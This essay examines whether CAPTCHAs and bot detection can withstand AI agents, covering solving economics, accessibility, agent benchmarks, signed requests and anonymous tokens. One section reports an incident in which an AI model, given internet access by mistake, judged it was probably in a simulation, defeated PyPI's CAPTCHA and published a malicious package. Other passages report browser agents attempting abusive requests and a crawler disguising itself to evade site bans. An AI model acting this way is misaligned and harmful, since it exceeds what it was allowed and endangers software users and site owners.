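# Can CAPTCHAs and bot detection survive capable AI agents on the web?

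## How CAPTCHAs and bot detection work, and what they stopped before AI agents

A CAPTCHA is an automated test meant to be easy for a person to pass and hard or expensive to automate. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In familiar versions, the user retypes a line of warped letters or clicks every bus in a grid of photographs. Websites use these tests against bots, which are programs that send requests to a website without a person operating them step by step. Many sites also pay for bot management services, which score each visit using network, browser and behaviour signals and then allow, challenge or block it.

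Most site owners welcome the bots that search engines use to index the web, because they want to appear in search results. Other bots cause trouble mainly because of their scale. A person who opens a free email account costs the provider very little, but a program can open thousands and send spam from all of them. Other programs fill comment sections with advertisements, copy a site's content wholesale (scraping), try guessed or stolen passwords on login pages, or buy up concert tickets for resale. Free services are especially vulnerable because, as Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, they depend on users looking at advertising, which programs don't do.

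Bots now account for about half of web traffic, by the counts of companies that sell protection against them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reported two such counts. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, put bots at 57.5% of requests for HTML pages in June 2026. That figure excludes the images, video and app data that make up much of what people load. The French security group Thales put the bot share at 53% in 2026 and said bot traffic overtook human traffic in 2023. No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to count. Detection systems recognise only bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern, so they count bots that pass for people as human.

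### From distorted text to risk scores

Two groups independently invented tests of this kind in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista used an early one against fraudulent registrations. In 2003, *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, by Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford, set out the theory and proposed building the test on a problem that AI researchers had not yet solved. Sites would have a reliable test for as long as the problem stayed unsolved, and a program that passed would be an advance in AI. A computer also had to be able to generate and mark the test without human help. Distorted text met these conditions at the time, because a program had to separate the letters before it could recognise any of them.

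Von Ahn and others at Carnegie Mellon University launched reCAPTCHA in 2007 to put all this typing to use. Each user saw two words from a scanned page. One had a known answer and served as the test. Scanning software had failed to read the other, so the user's answer helped to digitise the text. Google bought the service in 2009. Google's *Are you a robot?* (2014) introduced a checkbox for visitors who looked low-risk, while others still got a puzzle, increasingly a grid of photographs. Google dropped the puzzle in reCAPTCHA v3, released in late 2018, which runs in the background and gives the site a score. Cloudflare's Turnstile works similarly. In 2026 Google announced another variant, in which visitors scan a QR code with a phone.

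When someone opens a sign-up page that uses one of these services, the page loads a script from the provider's servers that starts collecting signals. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, lists many signals for reCAPTCHA v2. They include mouse movements, clicks, keyboard navigation, the browser's language and plugins, and every cookie that Google has set in the previous six months. The provider uses such signals to estimate how likely the visitor is to be a bot.

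A visitor with a good score gets through by ticking a box or without interruption, while a doubtful one gets a puzzle. Under reCAPTCHA v3, the site decides how to handle a poor score; Google suggests a second login step or review by a moderator. When a visitor passes, the provider sends the browser a token, which the browser submits with the form. The site's server then verifies the token with the provider and creates the account only if it is genuine. Without this verification, whoever runs a bot could fake a pass, because they control everything in its browser.

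Reputation strongly affects the score. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) ran a bot against Google's demonstration page with an empty browser, and then with the cookies and history of a real, active user. The average number of puzzles per pass fell from 8.4 to 2.7. Much of the test therefore takes place before any puzzle appears, and a person who clears cookies or browses privately starts at a disadvantage.

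### The price of a pass

Spammers can get past CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them. When a spammer's software meets a CAPTCHA, it forwards the image to a solving service. The service shows the image to a worker, who types the answer, and the software enters it on the site. Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade both as customers and as hired workers. Over about five months, they sent images from 25 popular sites and from reCAPTCHA to eight services. The median response time was 14 seconds, and for most services 86 to 89% of answers were correct. They estimated that the industry could solve on the order of a million CAPTCHAs a day.

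In 2010, CAPTCHA-solving services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 solutions. Workers' wages had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to around $0.75, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. Prices have since dropped to as little as $0.50 per 1,000 at services that combine human workers and software. The security company F5 tried the work at one of these services, 2Captcha, and found that it paid roughly $0.0004 per solution, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

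These prices make it possible to say what a CAPTCHA is worth as a defence. Let c be the attacker's cost per attempt and s the share of attempts that succeed. An attacker needs 1/s attempts on average for each pass, so a pass costs c/s, and abuse pays when one pass is worth more than that:

value of one pass > c/s

At $1 per 1,000 attempts and a success rate of 0.9, the threshold is $0.001/0.9, or about 0.11 cents. At $0.50 per 1,000, it is half that. Late answers also count as failures because sites set time limits. In an example from Motoyama and colleagues, a service charges $2 per 1,000 answers and returns 70% of them correct and on time, so the real price is $2.86 per 1,000 usable answers.

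Some abuse earns less than a ninth of a cent. The same researchers used an estimate that one pharmaceutical spam message brought in about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, a new email account has to send about 100 messages to cover the cost of its CAPTCHA. They warned that the revenue figure came from a single study of a different kind of spam, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact number. If the provider closes the account after 50 messages, the spammer loses money on it. A rate limit, which caps how many actions one visitor may take in a given time, also lowers what a solved CAPTCHA is worth.

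This is why Motoyama and colleagues described the CAPTCHA as an economic barrier more than a technical one. It costs a site little and annoys users less than heavier checks do, so a site can rely on it up to the point where an attacker would break even, then add the heavier checks. Google was already doing something similar in 2010, asking for confirmation by text message when, for instance, several sign-ups came from one network address. Anecdotal evidence suggested that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, became hard to find at any price. The operator of one solving service told the researchers that five to ten customers generated 75% of its traffic. This would be expected if the cost of solving had driven out all but the most efficient abusers.

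For years, cost also limited the use of software solvers. Suppose a solver costs $10,000 to write and succeeds 30% of the time, about what a specialised program managed against reCAPTCHA's 2008 text. It would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than hired labour at $0.50 per 1,000. Long before then, the site could change the puzzle, which is much easier than writing a new solver. Human workers adapted faster than software. When Microsoft deployed a test that asked users to tell cats from dogs, one service added it to its price list within five weeks.

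### Earlier reports that the CAPTCHA was dead

The advantage over software did not last. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network at Google to read house numbers. A similar network correctly transcribed 99.8% of the puzzles in reCAPTCHA's hardest category of distorted text. Google cited the result when it introduced the checkbox in 2014. MediaPost's *Google Identifies Robots Through Behavior* quoted its product manager as writing, "Distorted text, on its own, is no longer a dependable test." Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they had not weakened the service as a whole, because the text was by then only one cue among many in a risk score. Some of them worked on reCAPTCHA, so they had an obvious interest in saying this, but later evidence supports them.

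By 2023, published results showed machines outperforming people on several other types of puzzle. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the best attacks in earlier papers.

| Test | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
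| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the researchers ran no bots themselves, and the attacks they cite date from different years and targeted different versions of the puzzles. For distorted text, human "accuracy" means how often participants agreed with one another. On reCAPTCHA's images, bots did only slightly better than people. Still, a test that one person in five fails and a program usually passes does not reliably tell computers and humans apart.

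A year later, Plesner and colleagues went further and announced "the age beyond captchas". They fine-tuned a freely available image-recognition model on about 14,000 labelled pictures, and their bot solved 100% of reCAPTCHA v2's image challenges, compared with 68 to 71% for earlier attacks. The 100% means that every session ended in a pass, since a visitor who fails one puzzle can get another. The model's first guess at what a picture showed was right 82.4% of the time. The bot needed 2.7 puzzles per pass on average, and the one human subject needed 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

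The experiment also showed that the risk score behind the images still limited how often one visitor could pass, even though the images themselves no longer distinguished people from programs. When the bot visited repeatedly from one network address, it passed about 20 times. Google's system then served it puzzle after puzzle, and the researchers gave up after roughly 200. The bot completed 100 runs only after they hid that its visits came from one place.

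Sites therefore had reasons to keep their CAPTCHAs. In the formula, a perfect solver raises s to 1, but the attacker still pays c, which includes the cost of computing and of looking like many different visitors. That deters people who would abuse a site only if doing so were free. Each specialised solver of this generation also had to be trained on CAPTCHA images, according to *Robot Visions* (2026), a paper on breaking reCAPTCHA without such training. Current AI agents do not need a custom solver.

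CAPTCHAs also take up people's time and can drive away users, including a shop's potential customers. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month user study, estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA and argued that the service gave little protection and served mainly to track users. In a study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants dropped out, even though they were being paid. Those who met the CAPTCHA while creating an account, as they would on a real site, were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs.

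### Whom the tests shut out

Many disabled people cannot pass a CAPTCHA at all. Blind people use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud, but a screen reader cannot read a picture of warped letters. A text description that gave them the answer would also give it to every bot. Many people with low vision or dyslexia cannot read distorted letters either. In 2012 the accessibility organisation WebAIM reported that over 90% of the screen reader users in its survey found CAPTCHAs very or somewhat difficult.

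The usual alternative is a recording of spoken words or digits. It excludes people who are deaf or hard of hearing, and people who are both deaf and blind can use neither version. Designers add noise to the recording to confuse speech recognition, but the noise also confuses listeners. W3C describes an early press test in which four people with good hearing could not understand Hotmail's audio. The noise doesn't work well against machines either. Researchers at the University of Maryland passed Google's audio test 90% of the time using Google's own speech recognition. Some users who ask for the audio version now get no recording, only a message that their computer may be sending automated queries. Logic puzzles create a barrier for people with learning or cognitive disabilities (an arithmetic question is a poor test for someone with dyscalculia), and many tests require users to read English.

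Von Ahn acknowledged on the American Council of the Blind's radio show in 2008 that CAPTCHAs shut real people out, according to O'Reilly's *CAPTCHA*, a book passage on accessibility. Under New Zealand's official web guidance, agencies should avoid CAPTCHAs where possible.

W3C's working group wants sites that test for bots to make the test no harder than the evidence of attacks requires. If a hidden form field that only bots fill in is enough, the site should use that. A site that must interrupt people should do so rarely and offer several kinds of challenge that draw on different senses and abilities. Sites that use biometric checks should also offer more than one kind, since some people have no usable fingerprints.

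All else being equal, the group prefers checks that require nothing from the user, and it welcomed reCAPTCHA v3 for that reason. But many sites respond to a doubtful score by showing the old puzzle. Browsing privately, blocking cookies or navigating by keyboard, as many users of assistive software do, can trigger it. Invisible checks also depend on collecting personal data, and disabled people often don't want to reveal a disability to a website. The group saw more promise in having a trusted third party vouch for visitors without identifying them, though it warned that this can create privacy problems of its own.

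## How AI agents fare against the checks, and whether a user's agent counts as a bot

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on websites, often for a particular user. It takes a screenshot of the page, chooses where to click or what to type, and looks at the result before choosing its next action. It approaches a CAPTCHA the same way as any other page, using the on-screen instructions.

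### How well agents solve the puzzles

In *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents on ten families of puzzle, including distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and icons that the user must click in order. They built the puzzles themselves, so the results don't reflect the risk scoring that accompanies a live CAPTCHA. On a clean page, average success rates ranged from 9.4% to 90.0%. They then added irrelevant and deceptive content to the page, made some puzzles harder, and finally checked how each agent had arrived at its answer.

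| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Valid actions required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
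| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The harder puzzles came from five of the ten families, and the check on actions covered eight. In that last test, the result of each attempt was

pass = A × V

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and V is 1 only if the recorded actions fit a legitimate way of solving the puzzle. Depending on the family, the rules looked for clicks near the centre of the target, a continuous drag, or a series of legal moves. On the same eight families without this check, Opus 4.6 had scored 88.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.3%. Opus fell from 98.25% to 10% on sliders and from 96.5% to zero on restoring a scrambled picture. It usually found the answer but did not enter it in a way that the rules accepted.

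A site could adopt similar rules, as long as real people pass them. Developers can also train agents to behave differently, and training has closed other gaps quickly. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 puzzles of 20 types, each with a recorded solution. On 4,000 test puzzles, three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, while two human volunteers averaged 94.1%. A small, freely available model scored 11.4%, largely because it seldom pressed the submit button. After training on 12,000 puzzles, it scored 70.5%, higher than all three commercial models.

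The trained model solved 70.5% of the puzzles with one attempt at each and 86.0% with five. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would have solved 99.8% (1 − 0.295⁵), so the model failed some puzzles repeatedly. Four of the 20 puzzle types accounted for three-fifths of the gap between the model and the volunteers, even though the model had trained on all 20.

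Neither study included the newest models, such as Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The security writer Bruce Schneier found conflicting evidence about them in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), including unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. Completing the game doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but Schneier's own readers failed several levels. More reasoning doesn't always help. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, described a model that overruled a simple script's correct answer and lost 20 points as a result. Weaker models followed their instructions and kept the script's answer.

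### A long struggle to register one account

Schneier's other piece of evidence was an incident that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a cybersecurity exercise against a fictional company. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model planned to upload malicious code to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and needed an account there. PyPI's bot protection was an early sign that the target was real. The model wrote in its reasoning that the situation "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

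The model then spent most of the session trying to register and upload. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), pages 45 to 140 of the transcript cover its attempts to build a CAPTCHA solver. It had trouble reading the images and clicking in the right place. It went over the same pictures repeatedly and once took so long that the challenge expired. After it passed, it met the CAPTCHA again when it tried to log back in.

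The model got its account and published the malicious package, although news coverage focused on its struggle with the CAPTCHA. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the test had stumped a bot. PyPI removed the package within an hour of publication, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

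The model took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to upload the package and publishing it. Only some of these went to the CAPTCHA, since it also spent hundreds looking for an email provider and a phone number. By the break-even reasoning that applies to human solvers, getting through this way was very expensive. A spammer who needed thousands of accounts could not have paid for that much computing each time, though an attacker who needs only one account may be willing to.

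Anthropic had run the model without the cybersecurity safeguards that it adds to released products, so the incident shows what the model could do but is little evidence of how Claude handles a CAPTCHA in ordinary use. Other AI tools can also be faster than the model was in that incident. The United Nations University described a tool, built around an off-the-shelf vision model, that gets through reCAPTCHA v2's picture grids in two to three seconds.

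### What the invisible checks respond to

Many sites no longer show most visitors a puzzle. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites for four major CAPTCHA services and found at least one on 35,786. Two-thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3, the version without puzzles. Puzzle benchmarks therefore leave out the check an agent is most likely to meet.

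The researchers built seven protected login pages and tested seven solving services and eight AI agents on them. The services passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that supported Cloudflare's Turnstile always passed that too. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. Their average success rate against reCAPTCHA v3 was only 23%, and the best service reached 63%. This is probably because a solving service obtains the pass somewhere else, while v3 scores the session in which the pass originated.

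An agent controls a browser, so it has its own session. Ousat and colleagues tested which part of the session mattered by changing only the browser and keeping the agent and task the same. With a newly installed browser, two agents failed reCAPTCHA v3 in all 20 attempts. With a browser that had an established account and a long history of ordinary use, the same agents passed at least 18 times out of 20, and the few failures were due to the agents' own mistakes. Turnstile depended less on history and more on how the software controlled the browser.

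Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, compared five systems in *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, running 150 automated sessions against each on tasks such as signing up and writing a review. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Roundtable's own product came first. The three systems that analysed behaviour as well as the device did better than the two that relied mainly on the device and network. Bots typed at an unnaturally even pace, for example, and never corrected anything.

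Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha scored next best, and FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile came last. Simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents each accounted for a third of the sessions, so the overall rates do not show how well each system caught agents. ChatGPT's agent, for example, got past reCAPTCHA v3 on the sign-up form. Roundtable's *Proof of Human* also reported that v3 failed to detect agents using real browsers, including OpenAI's Operator.

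*Broken Gates* gives more weight to the browser, and its design is better suited to finding a cause. Commercial detection systems differ in many ways at once, so ranking them cannot show which signal made the difference. When only the browser changes and the verdict reverses, the browser is responsible. Still, HLL scores fell when actions had to be valid, which suggests that the way an agent moves and clicks carries information. reCAPTCHA v3 may give that behaviour less weight than an established history. Programs can also learn to imitate behaviour, and Ousat and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained mouse movements earned passing scores from v3.

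History is a problematic signal for sites because an agent working in its user's own browser inherits it. A customer's shopping assistant gets through, which the shop may well want, but so does an abuser who obtains an established browser profile. A person who has just bought a computer may not get through, because its browser has no history yet.

### False alarms and vendors' claims

A catch rate means little without the share of real people that the system also flags, because a system that flagged every visitor would catch every agent. Roundtable acknowledged that it had not measured that share. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, raised the same objection to a test by Resemble AI. Resemble AI said that six existing tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised agents and that its own product, RAD-S1, caught at least 98.8%. The company gave neither a sample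 size nor an error rate for human visitors.

The missing number can matter more than the published one. Let p be the share of visits that come from agents, d the share of agents that the system flags, and f the share of people it flags by mistake. The share of flagged visits that are really people is then

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

On a site where 2% of visits come from agents, a detection system that catches 98.8% of them may still flag mostly humans. If it also flags 5% of human visits, 71% of the visits it flags are human. If it flags 0.01% of human visits, only about 0.5% of flagged visits are human. Vendors could advertise the same catch rate for both systems, but a shop that blocked every visit flagged by the first would mostly be turning away customers.

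According to AIMultiple, DataDome, another vendor, says that fewer than one person in 10,000 sees a challenge. AIMultiple tested 92 domains that use DataDome and measured a block rate of 16.0%. Customers choose how strict to be, so this doesn't measure the best that the product can do. It is easier to avoid false alarms when a system blocks little, so the two figures need to come from the same settings. Counting false alarms also requires knowing who was human, which is hard to establish when a person sees a challenge and leaves.

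Many sites have little protection against bots. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten of DataDome's test bots. DataDome has a commercial interest in that finding, and some of those sites may have nothing a bot could abuse.

hCaptcha claims that its puzzles cut the volume of attacks by 70 to 90%. In a post on their effectiveness, hCaptcha (2026) said that CAPTCHAs work partly by slowing attackers down and raising their costs. A large fall in volume fits that account: an attacker who loses money at one site goes to another, even if software can solve the puzzle. *Broken Gates* offers some support. Only two of the seven solving services handled hCaptcha at all, and one of them succeeded just 58% of the time on its harder puzzles. But attack volume doesn't show how many of the remaining attempts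 succeed, or how many people give up at the puzzle.

Cloudflare's Precursor monitors a visitor's whole session rather than a single moment. Solving services have a poor record against reCAPTCHA v3, which suggests this approach could work, since a pass obtained elsewhere would not help for long. An agent working in its user's browser is harder to detect because its session has a real history, so only its behaviour could distinguish it from the user.

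### When the agent works for a customer

Agents do not always try to pass CAPTCHAs or login checks. OpenAI introduced Operator in January 2025 with a rule that the user takes over when a CAPTCHA appears. When Google released a browser-operating version of Gemini 2.5 in October 2025, it listed bypassing CAPTCHAs among the risky actions that developers could have the model refuse or refer to the user. Comet, the browser from the AI search company Perplexity, was stricter. In every trial in *Broken Gates*, it declined to fill in or submit the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Roundtable also found that many agents refused CAPTCHAs, although most of those that tried solved them easily.

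When an agent must hand the CAPTCHA to its user, the puzzle tests whether a person is present rather than whether software can recognise a bus. Solving it takes a few seconds, which is manageable for someone supervising one agent but not for someone running a thousand. This works only if the agent's maker enforces the handover, and developers can modify open-source agents to remove it. Makers' other restrictions have not always held up. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) tested common browser agents on 20 kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts and checking stolen payment cards, and reported that they attempted nearly every malicious request. hCaptcha sells protection against such abuse.

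A user's agent is a bot by the usual technical definition, because no one operates it step by step. The dispute is over whether a site should treat it as one. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of fetching pages from sites that had barred it. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all automated programs from them in robots.txt, the file that states what such programs may fetch. It then asked Perplexity's service about the sites and received detailed answers. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped.

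Perplexity replied that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling the web to build a store of content. In its view, the program is the user's assistant and should be able to read what the user could read. Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for millions of daily requests that came from an outside browser service. That objection applies to Cloudflare's estimate of the traffic, but it does less to explain why content from the test domains appeared in Perplexity's answers when those domains banned all automated programs. The remaining disagreement is whether such a ban should apply to a request that a person has just made.

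Amazon took a similar disagreement to court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the assistant did so without identifying itself as an agent. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the customer's permissions. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, citing strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. Neither interim decision finally settled whether the user's permission is enough.

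Perplexity's case is strongest when the agent does what its user would have done, at about the same pace. People already choose their own browsers, and blind users rely on software to read and operate pages. A shop that accepts an order typed by hand loses little by accepting the same order from an assistant. The site's case is that it has to deal with fraud and server load, and it cannot see the user's instructions. It may also earn money from ads that an agent ignores. If the site cannot tell agents from people, it cannot set a lower rate limit for agents or ask them for confirmation before a purchase.

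Some companies want agents' business and have built separate tools for them. Fortune (2026) listed Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among those that have launched command-line tools for agents, which let software make requests without using a web page. It also reported that about a quarter of developers now design their programming interfaces mainly for agents, and that more than half of those developers worry about unauthorised access by agents.

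A site that wants to allow some agents and block others must first recognise them. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to identify browsing agents, notes that many use browsers based on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, and give sites the same generic description as any other Chromium-based browser. Some operators identify their agents, and a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let them prove it with a signature. But signing is voluntary, so it doesn't help sites find agents whose operators don't identify them.

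## Signed agents, attested devices and anonymous tokens

In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026), Cloudflare argued that a website needs to know what a visitor is doing, and rarely whether the visitor is human. "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," the company wrote. Either kind of visitor might attack the site, fake views of its ads, or use far more server capacity than the visit is worth. The argument was a notable shift for Cloudflare, which sells bot detection and had accused Perplexity eight months earlier of disguising its software as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare still considers it critical to detect automation, but it now puts an assistant that books concert tickets in the same class as a customer who books them by hand.

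A site that acts on visitors' conduct must be able to hold them to account, for example by cutting off one that sends too many requests. According to Cloudflare, access control can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so anyone can connect with any software, and a blocked visitor can return under a new account. "Log in with" buttons add accountability, but they let a third party learn which sites the user visits. An anonymous and accountable system would need someone to set and enforce rules, and nobody has widely deployed such a system for visitors. The closest precedent is for websites, which get their identity certificates from authorities that must follow common rules.

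Cloudflare would have search engines, AI platforms and other large operators sign their requests, because they send millions of them and have little need for privacy. People, and the assistants working for them, would stay anonymous and carry proof of good behaviour. Cloudflare also calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web, so it wants a system for this second group that is decentralised, keeps users anonymous and proves good behaviour. It concedes that it does not yet fully know how to build one. If nobody works out how, it expects more sites to require an account before they show anything.

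### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for these signatures, replaces weaker forms of identification. Any program can copy the line of text that identifies a well-known agent, and lists of network addresses are unreliable when many companies rent the same cloud servers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026) of Cloudflare and Google, describes the proposed standard.

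The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. When its agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign a short text containing the site's domain or the page's full address, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. The agent attaches the signature to the request, usually with a pointer to the public key. The site fetches that key, or uses a stored copy, and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.

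Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Before a signature expires, someone who obtained the signed request could send it again, so the agent should also include a random number that it never reuses while the signature is valid. This only helps if the site records the numbers it has received.

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed the request. It is no evidence of good intent, since a fraudster can also publish a key and sign requests with it, and it doesn't prove that the user consented. A request can carry several signatures, such as one from a browser service and one from the company renting it, but these only record who signed which parts. A signature would have resolved Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's shopping assistant did not identify itself, but not the question of whose permission the assistant needed.

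OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare all sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare. In *The age of agents* (August 2025), Lee announced the first four products Cloudflare would list as "signed agents": ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Payment networks use the same method for shopping agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a shop check that Visa has approved an agent and whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth. In these schemes the network vets the agent first, so the shop gets more than an operator's name.

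Someone has to decide which signatures to trust, and Cloudflare is well placed to do so. Operators apply through a form and must follow Cloudflare's policy to be listed in its directory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, fears that sites will admit only bots on a preapproved list and charge them for access. Researchers, archivists and startups that could not pay would lose access to much of the web. EFF accepts that aggressive bots can knock sites offline, but objects to a standard that would also make it easier to shut out competitors and critics.

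Under the protocol, a site can verify signatures itself or exchange keys directly with an operator, without using Cloudflare. But small sites are likely to leave verification to whichever company already protects them, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that even a public list of keys raises the question of who controls it. Sites can already block every bot they don't recognise, and signatures make such blocking easier, so EFF's concern is reasonable even if Cloudflare runs its directory fairly.

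The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for this purpose, announced in *WG Action*. Progress has been slow. According to minutes from the Montréal meeting (IETF, 2025), several participants asked the group to define the problem before going further with the documents. One also warned that anyone can post someone else's public key at their own web address. The group's July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) gave 40 minutes to signatures and 40 to *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a proposal to let a bot prove that it meets a site's policy without giving its name. In August, Meunier and Major revised their draft and aimed it at the IETF's standards track. The draft's title code still included Meunier's name instead of the working group's, which normally means that the group has not adopted a draft.

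### Tokens that the issuer cannot recognise

A platform's signature doesn't help a site stop one abusive user. In *Anonymous credentials* (2025), Cloudflare pointed out that a site that blocks an AI platform after an attack also blocks the platform's honest customers. Signing each user's name would solve this problem, but it would also let sites track people.

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard that Cloudflare has supported since 2019, uses anonymous tokens instead. An attester first checks the user, which an AI platform could do when its customer logs in. An issuer then signs a limited number of tokens, perhaps 100 an hour, and the user's software sends one with each request. The site accepts a token if the issuer's signature is valid and nobody has used the token before.

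For privacy, the issuer has to sign the token without seeing it. One version uses RSA, a signature scheme with a public modulus n, a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. The issuer chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, modulo n. The user's software picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer

m·r^e

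The issuer signs this by raising it to the power d:

(m·r^e)^d = m^d·r^(ed) = m^d·r (mod n)

The software divides by r to get m^d, the issuer's signature on m. Any site can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m.

For example, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and let the user pick m = 5 and r = 2. The user sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The issuer computes 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33, and returns it. The user divides this by 2 to get 14, and the site confirms that 14³ is 5 modulo 33.

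The issuer saw only the number 7. When token 5 is used later, the issuer cannot connect the two, because 7 could equally have come from token 2 with r = 26. For any token and any number the issuer has signed, exactly one value of r links them. The user chose r at random, so every match is equally likely, and even unlimited computing power would not reveal the right one. The same argument holds for real systems, which format the token before signing and use a modulus hundreds of digits long. But it covers only the token, and a network address, a cookie or the timing of a visit can still identify the user.

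Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' network addresses. The issuer cannot revoke tokens, which seriously limits their value as a defence against abuse. If someone receives 100 tokens and starts an attack after using two, the other 98 still work. The tokens also use about 500 kilobytes of data per 1,000 requests.

A newer scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens, replaces the stack of tokens with one credential containing a hidden counter. After each use, the site either returns an updated credential, whose counter it can lower, or ends the visitor's access by returning nothing. The site does not learn the counter's value or who the visitor is. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* reports that by November 2025 Cloudflare and Google were exploring the scheme to set rate limits for AI agents.

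### Phones as a source of trust

Anonymous tokens are only as useful as the check required to get them. If an issuer grants them for solving CAPTCHAs, an agent that solves CAPTCHAs can collect as many as its rate limit allows, then open another account. Device attestation ties the check to hardware through a cryptographic statement, rooted in a device's hardware or system software, that the device is genuine and runs approved software. This makes collecting tokens at scale more expensive, because a thousand phones cost much more than a thousand accounts.

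Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022, combining attestation with Privacy Pass. Apple's devices can obtain a limited batch of tokens and use them on websites without the visits being linked. In its developer instructions, *Challenge*, Apple told sites to choose an issuer they trusted and suggested Cloudflare and Fastly for testing. In *PACT* (2026), its technical account of a proposed alternative, Mozilla agreed that the tokens protect privacy and show that rate limits work. It objected that wider use would make access to the web depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers, who also decide what software that hardware may run. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the token issuer doesn't collude with the party vouching for the device, which is hard to ensure once any company can take either role.

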